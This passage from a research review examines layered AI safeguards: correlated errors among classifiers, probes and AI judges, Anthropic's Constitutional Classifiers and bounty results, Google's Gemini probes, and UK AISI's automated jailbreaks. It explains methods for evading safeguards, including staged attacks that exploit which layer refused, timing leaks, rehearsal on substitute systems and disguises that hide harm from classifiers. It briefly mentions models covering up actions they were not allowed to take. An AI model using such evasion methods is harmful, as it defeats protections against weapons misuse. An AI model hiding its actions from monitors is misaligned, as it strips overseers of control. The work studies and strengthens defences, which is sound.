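But the second attack also failed 78% of the time on unprotected Vicuna. The classifier cut its success rate only from 22% to 19%, compared with 74% to 3% for the main attack. The classifier's real effect on the second attack may be somewhat larger, because the attacks on safeguards continued searching from the results of the unprotected run. It still looks far smaller than the effect on the main attack.

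In contrast, the refusal-priming prompt had no measurable effect on the main attack but cut the second attack's success to 7%. A developer who tested only the main attack would have discarded it. Pairing it with the guard classifier would come close to Littlewood and Strigini's idea of choosing safeguards that cover each other's weaknesses, though the prompt alone made the model refuse 39% of harmless requests. The researchers attacked four pairs of safeguards as combined systems, but not this pair.

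### Old models and safeguards that rarely fail

Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B date from 2023 and are very small by current standards. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their results may not apply to leading models, proprietary safeguards or conversations with several turns. Current systems also differ widely from one another. The research organisation FAR.AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of reliably breaking safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

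On Llama 2 without safeguards, the main attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so a handful of requests can change the result. The control correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs. Repeating the experiment on a stronger model would not be enough, because the method works best on safeguards that often fail, while operators most need to know about those that seldom do. Anthropic's comparison of probe and classifier errors therefore matters more for current systems.

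Some patterns carried over to Llama 2. Attacks on the six safeguards other than the guard classifier succeeded on 6.3% of requests, compared with an estimate of 1.3% from separate tests and 5.3% for the best safeguard alone. Request difficulty explained 34% of the association on Llama 2, compared with 71% on Vicuna, so the Vicuna figure does not apply to safeguards in general.

### Rules and AI judges that check agent actions

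*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) used much newer models but no attacker. Yang tested systems that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the action's text for patterns, and four were language models acting as judges. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a system should block.

The rules missed 13.4% of these and one judge missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% had 5.2% in common, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

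Yang expresses joint failure as an equivalent number of independent safeguards:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge, it is about 2.1, slightly more than two independent safeguards would give. Other pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6, and rules paired with one judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1. A judge from another developer, DeepSeek, overlapped with the others about as much as judges from the same developer did.

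Studies of AI judges in other settings also found correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, which made nine judges worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors tend to fail together when they read the same source of evidence, and that adding a rule-based check helps.

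Yang's result for rules is promising but limited. The study did not establish that rules and judges are independent, and the 1.3% figure is based on only seven harmful actions that both missed. The rules were also partly based on two of the three collections. On the third, which covered unfamiliar areas such as cloud services, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions. On a collection from another team, the overlap between the misses of rules and judges was about midway between the level expected from independence and complete overlap.

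Improving one safeguard didn't necessarily improve the system. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rules' misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through.

An attacker could also write an action that matches none of the rules. In the jailbreak experiment, for example, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt with an added string of unnatural text but none of the fluent ones.

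### Making layered safeguards harder to attack

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a staged attack, which targets safeguards one at a time. It succeeded on 71% of requests against a layered system that standard attacks had failed to beat. The attacker could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, and some commercial systems reveal this too.

One defense is to make all refusals look alike. If a filter returns an error message while the model writes a polite explanation, an attacker can tell which of them blocked the request and work on that one next. The system can avoid this by having the model write the refusal even when a filter made the decision.

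Timing can reveal the same information, since a filter that stops a request before the model runs will usually respond sooner. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest running every stage even after one has flagged the request. This uses computing power on requests the system will refuse anyway and makes those refusals slower.

Even if developers hide which safeguard acted, an attacker can practise on a similar system. Attacks developed this way succeeded on 33% of requests against a target that the attacker had never used. The third recommendation is therefore to make safeguard models unlike any that the public can obtain, by training them on private data or starting from an unreleased model. Developers should also avoid releasing close relatives of these models or offering them as a separate moderation service. Bailey and colleagues found that an attack designed for one detector often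 fools another, and these measures could help against that.

The researchers did not test these measures. The fall from 71% to 33% gives only a rough idea of what secrecy might achieve, because the second attacker had no feedback from the target but had full access to the substitute. The test system also used fairly small models, but it was allowed to refuse up to 15% of harmless requests. According to *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the work, that is far more than practical systems could tolerate.

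### How a defender can measure joint failure

These studies suggest a procedure for a developer who wants to know whether a new safeguard is worth adding:

1. Collect harmful requests of several kinds, along with similar harmless ones. Check that attacks on the unprotected model sometimes succeed and that the model answers some of the harmless requests. Otherwise there will be too little variation to measure. With 100 requests, a typical 95% interval for a correlation was 0.34 wide, and cutting that to about 0.11 would take roughly 900.
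2. Attack the unprotected model at least three times and record how far the runs agree. On Llama 2, the first two runs gave a control of 0.50, higher than any pair of safeguards. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, and eight pairs were then above it.
3. Attack each safeguard separately with at least two different kinds of attack, and keep the prompts. Repeat this for each category of harm, because two safeguards may overlap in one category and not in another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends reporting a separate result with a confidence interval for each type of fault.
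4. Run all the saved prompts past every safeguard and the unprotected model. Remove any safeguard that makes no difference, or adjust its threshold. For the rest, count the otherwise successful attacks that each one stops and the others miss.
5. Assemble the system with the thresholds it will use in service, and measure false refusals on the whole. Decide in advance whether sending a case to a human counts as stopping it. In Yang's study, this choice changed one judge's miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8% and reversed five conclusions.
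6. Attack the assembled system with full knowledge of its design. Compare the result with the best single safeguard under an equally thorough attack, and keep the new safeguard only if the gain justifies the extra false refusals. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate of that attack could still be about 1%.
7. Repeat the test after changing a model, a threshold or the order of the safeguards, and record which model version answers each call. In Yang's study, a different version from the one requested handled 50 of one judge's 112 batches, usually with no other sign of the change.

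## Red-teaming of safeguards in production systems

People who attack a hosted service usually see only its replies, and the operator has to keep false refusals far below the 5% that many laboratory tests allow. The fullest public account of a defence tested under these conditions is of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which protect Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

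Constitutional Classifiers are named for a written set of rules about what Claude may and may not help with, which Anthropic uses to generate the classifiers' training examples. The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

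### Reading each reply with its prompt

Cunningham and colleagues found that this design failed when harm was visible only in the combination of prompt and reply. Some requests became recognisable as harmful only once the model began to answer, and some harmful replies looked harmless when classified without the prompt.

Such disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 49% and 32.3% under two of the disguises. Hiding harm from the classifiers therefore made answers worse without preventing them, much as in the SQL experiment. The gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

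The replacement is an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model generates them. It needed no special training because the existing prompt classifier worked well in this role. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model now processed the replies.

### Escalating instead of refusing

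To use less computing power, the system first screens every exchange with a smaller classifier and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so the smaller classifier can have a low threshold for flagging exchanges.

The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. Together, the two stages therefore used roughly 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43, of the compute needed to run the larger second-stage classifier on everything. The underlying models were also more efficient, and with both savings the system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

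A cascade like this can catch only what its first stage escalates. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the system misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%. The second stage alone would miss only 5% if it read everything and performed equally well. The cascade refuses only when both safeguards flag a request, so an attacker needs to evade only one. This is tolerable because the first stage's threshold is loose, which makes it hard for an attack to stay below it.

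### A probe that scores every token

In the final version, a linear probe replaces the first-stage classifier. It reads activations from every layer of the protected model, and versions that read fewer layers let more attacks through.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label describes a whole conversation, while the probe has to score each token as it appears. Harmful conversations often start harmlessly, so if training treated every token in them as harmful, the probe would learn to score harmless openings as harmful.

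Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. The first averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 each score −2, the average is about −1.4, which the probe converts to a probability of 0.20. Sixteen tokens that each score 1 give a probability of 0.73, so steady moderate evidence outweighs one high-scoring token. In deployment, the probe uses a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

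The second change gives each position in the training text a weight proportional to

exp(average score / τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. At τ = 1, the value used, a position that scores 2 counts about 55 times as much as one that scores −2. The probe can therefore give the innocent opening of a harmful conversation a low score at almost no penalty. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation costs it a lot, which is appropriate because one such alarm would stop the reply.

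The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. Attacks got past it about 1.4% of the time, almost as rarely as they got past a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes such false alarms to probes that still rely on a few high-scoring tokens, such as technical terms in an ordinary biology discussion. Its training method averages the eight highest-scoring windows in a conversation and penalises uneven scores in harmless ones. The paper reports a 35.55% gain in recall over earlier streaming probes at a 1% false positive rate.

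Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so a single alarming word can appear in all eight. The requirement for sustained evidence is therefore weaker than it sounds. It could also let through a short harmful passage in a long harmless reply.

### How the probe and the classifier decide together

When the probe's score passes the escalation threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then computes

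final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and refuses if the result is too high. The table shows four cases with invented scores, an escalation threshold of −3 and a refusal threshold of 0.

| Probe score | Classifier score | Final score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4, if the system had run it | – | Reply continues |
| −2 | 4 | 0.7 | System refuses |
| −2 | 2 | −0.2 | Reply continues |
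| 2 | −2 | 0.2 | System refuses |

In the first case, the probe is a single point of attack for this part of the defence, because an attacker who lowers its score far enough avoids the classifier. In the third case, the classifier alone would have refused the request, but the low probe score outweighs the classifier's score. A rule that refused when either score was high would stop both attacks, but it would also refuse more harmless requests and require running the classifier on all traffic.

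Several features make the first case harder to reach than it looks. The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, roughly a hundred times the share the system eventually flagged, so an attacker has to appear much more harmless than an ordinary refusal threshold would require. They also have to keep the score low throughout the reply. Claude's refusal training is still in place too, though outside testers have found it much easier to get past than the classifiers.

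### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic paid outside participants to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about weapons, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to reach that level of detail on all eight.

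| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found by participants | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.050% |

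Participants estimated that they spent an average of 27 hours developing each universal jailbreak for the oldest system. The one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

The final system also adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Its flag rate was 0.05% over a month of scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, far below the original 2025 system's 0.38% but slightly above the rates of the two intermediate versions. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper gives it as a share of all queries. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, so the true rate of false refusals is probably lower.

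The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. One discovery in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 queries, a range that includes the oldest system's rate of 1.87. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable per query, a result at least this favourable to the newest would occur about 15% of the time.

Anthropic also changed the programme along the way. For the last two systems, it gave participants sample questions with scoring guides, which should have helped them and makes the low rates more impressive. But queries no longer used up credits, so participants may have made more careless attempts. The 198,000 attempts on the final system work out at almost two a minute. Anthropic also cut rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting some that would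 have counted as high-risk.

The two-stage system gives a more serious reason for caution. Participants found no universal jailbreak for it, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants also found no universal jailbreak for the final system, but that result comes from the same kind of programme, with about a third as many queries.

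The researchers also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. One such bug can make both the probe and the classifier fail.

### Whether the probe and the classifier make different mistakes

Anthropic describes the probe and the external classifier as complementary, each detecting some things the other can't. The evidence comes from the same 7,000 or so exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues ranked them by each detector's score and found that the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also cut attack success substantially, while combining the two text classifiers cut it only modestly.

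This is expected in theory for safeguards that use different evidence. It is still notable, because the probe was trained on labels from another text classifier, which should have made its errors more similar to those of text classifiers. In the experiment by He and colleagues, probes built for ordinary models still detected harmful intent, with an AUROC of about 0.99, after the models had learned to communicate in ciphers, whereas a text classifier would have to decode the cipher first.

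But a rank correlation covers all the exchanges, while joint failure depends on the few that both detectors miss. Two detectors could rank a thousand obvious attacks differently and still miss the same ten difficult ones. The participants who wrote the exchanges were also probably attacking systems guarded by text classifiers and no probe, which would fill the collection with attacks that a probe can easily catch. The combination's better performance is stronger evidence than the correlation, although it comes from the same collection. The researchers also chose the weights for each combination using the test data, but that probably matters little because equal weights did nearly as well for this pair.

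Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate Claude's internal representations than its output. This is plausible for attackers who see only Claude's replies. In laboratory tests, however, attackers with more access used ordinary text to fool probes. Cunningham and colleagues don't report any attack aimed specifically at their probe.

### Google's probes for Gemini

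Google's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and are applied only to the prompt. Kramár and colleagues trained them on short prompts and found that some failed almost completely on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a guard classifier on the same prompts.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
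|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Averaging the scores fails because the harmless text far outweighs the harmful request. If 200 tokens score 5 and 900,000 score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as without the request. Taking the highest scores avoids this, but a few of the 900,000 harmless tokens are likely to score high by chance. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest average, a compromise similar to Anthropic's smoothing. Training on long prompts also worked, but it raised the cost of training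 22-fold.

The last column shows results from what Kramár and colleagues call adaptive red-teaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once, without feedback from the probe, and an automated check confirmed that the replies were still harmful. This falls short of a targeted attack in the sense used here, yet the selected probe still missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

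The probes look much better on the paper's overall error score, where the best ones are close to Gemini 2.5 Flash. That score weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This makes sense for a service where attacks are very rare, but two detectors with similar scores can differ greatly in how many attacks they miss.

Google's researchers also tested a cascade. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a prompted Gemini model decides the cases in between. With Gemini deciding about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower error than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. As in Anthropic's system, a low enough probe score lets a request through without a second check, but Google's probe can also block a request by itself. The work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

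### Attackers who learn from each attempt

Testing a safeguard with a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how quickly an attacker improves with practice. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* measured this for a probe that detects high-stakes conversations in Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5 as the attacker, the probe missed 8% of the high-stakes conversations in the first batch and 63.6% in the second half of the run, after GPT-5 had seen which attempts worked. The probe's false alarm rate on conversations that GPT-5 wrote to trigger it rose from 20% to 88%.

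The probe's miss rate rose from 12% to 42% when Llama 3.3 70B was the attacker, but stayed at about 4% with GPT-OSS-120B, which seemed to learn nothing. A developer who tested only with GPT-OSS-120B would have thought the probe was robust. The attackers got brief reasons with each result, which a hosted service wouldn't provide. The AI judge that supplied the correct labels also sometimes made mistakes.

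*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests companies' safeguards, reports that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack's only feedback was whether each attempt was blocked. Bailey and colleagues had left open whether so little feedback would be enough to beat a probe. It was enough to beat these deployed classifiers, but UK AISI describes them as separate models that monitor the conversation, so the result doesn't settle how a system with a probe would do.

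The testers got past the models' own refusals with a basic jailbreak, and describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. If so, refusal training adds little protection once the classifiers fail.

### Watching accounts and traffic

The attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries for each system. UK AISI ran it on OpenAI's classifier from accounts exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. It therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries and layering defences to avoid a single point of failure, especially one that attackers can optimise against directly.

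This kind of monitoring uses evidence that a probe or guard classifier lacks when it judges one exchange at a time. The prompt that finally works may look harmless, but finding it usually takes many failed attempts. Suppose an attacker spreads 600,000 queries evenly over 1,000 accounts. At a flag rate of 0.05%, an ordinary account would average 0.3 flags after 600 queries. If the system flags only 5% of the attacker's queries, each of the attacker's accounts will average about 30.

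A working biologist's account might also collect many flags, so an operator would need to review cases before banning anyone. Attackers can also practise on a similar system, as in the STACK experiment, and use only the finished attack on the target, so the operator sees few failed attempts.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) applies the same idea to activations. A two-sample test checks whether two collections of data could plausibly come from the same source. Here, it compares ordinary prompts with recent traffic, in which harmless prompts may greatly outnumber attacks. The method needs no examples of attacks, and it identifies the features that made the traffic look unusual. It detected a collection of jailbreaks on Llama 3 significantly better than standard tests did. It is presumably weaker against an attacker who sends only a few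 prompts.

Anthropic also has Claude review its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude after each reply whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it was and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate.

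Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for automatic refusals but may be acceptable for choosing what to examine further. Since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and Anthropic has used the results to improve its other classifiers. However, the same model writes the reply and judges it, so a disguise that keeps the harm signal low during the conversation could also affect the assessment. Models sometimes recognise harm when asked about it, though, even after failing to act on it.

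Finding misuse helps only if the operator acts on it. UK AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about its attack before publication, and both developed specific countermeasures. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough, because the attack is a general method of searching for new weaknesses. The retraining experiment by Bailey and colleagues supports that doubt. Fixing jailbreaks quickly shortens the time each one is useful but doesn't guarantee that new ones become harder to find.

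### How far developers rely on internal monitors

Anthropic and Google each pair their production probes with a language model that can recheck some exchanges. The probe's main advantage in these designs is that it takes little compute, so it can screen everything. Neither company presents a probe as secure enough to use alone.

Reliance on internal monitors may still grow, because other ways of monitoring models are becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to deploy monitors that read activations. Some of its production monitors are already based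 on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey is mainly concerned with misbehaviour by the model itself, such as attempts to cover up actions it was not allowed to take. A monitor built to catch this may not face an outside attacker who searches for inputs that fool it, so its success would be weak evidence that it also works against jailbreaks.

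### What bounty programmes cannot show

A bounty programme measures what its participants can do with the time and rewards on offer. Anthropic explains in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it may need to stop more sophisticated attackers than such programmes can simulate, including state-sponsored teams. It set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. In October 2026 it declared the goal met, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. A determined attacker with similar automation might therefore find jailbreaks that hundreds of participants had missed.

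The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes every system tested as vulnerable to some form of bypass. It also reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

Anthropic's programme concentrated on attacks that worked on most or all of eight questions, but a real attacker may need the answer to only one or two. An attack that fully answered five of the eight would not have counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The scoring compared each answer's level of detail with an unguarded model's but didn't establish whether the instructions would work, so some counted attacks may have been less dangerous than they looked.

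Participants attacked the whole system, which is the main limitation in judging whether the probe is a single point of attack. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't show how many attacks the probe stopped, how many the classifier stopped, or whether the successful one got through by keeping the probe's score below the escalation threshold. Anthropic could find out by running the stored attempts through each part separately and then asking experts who know the design to attack the probe.
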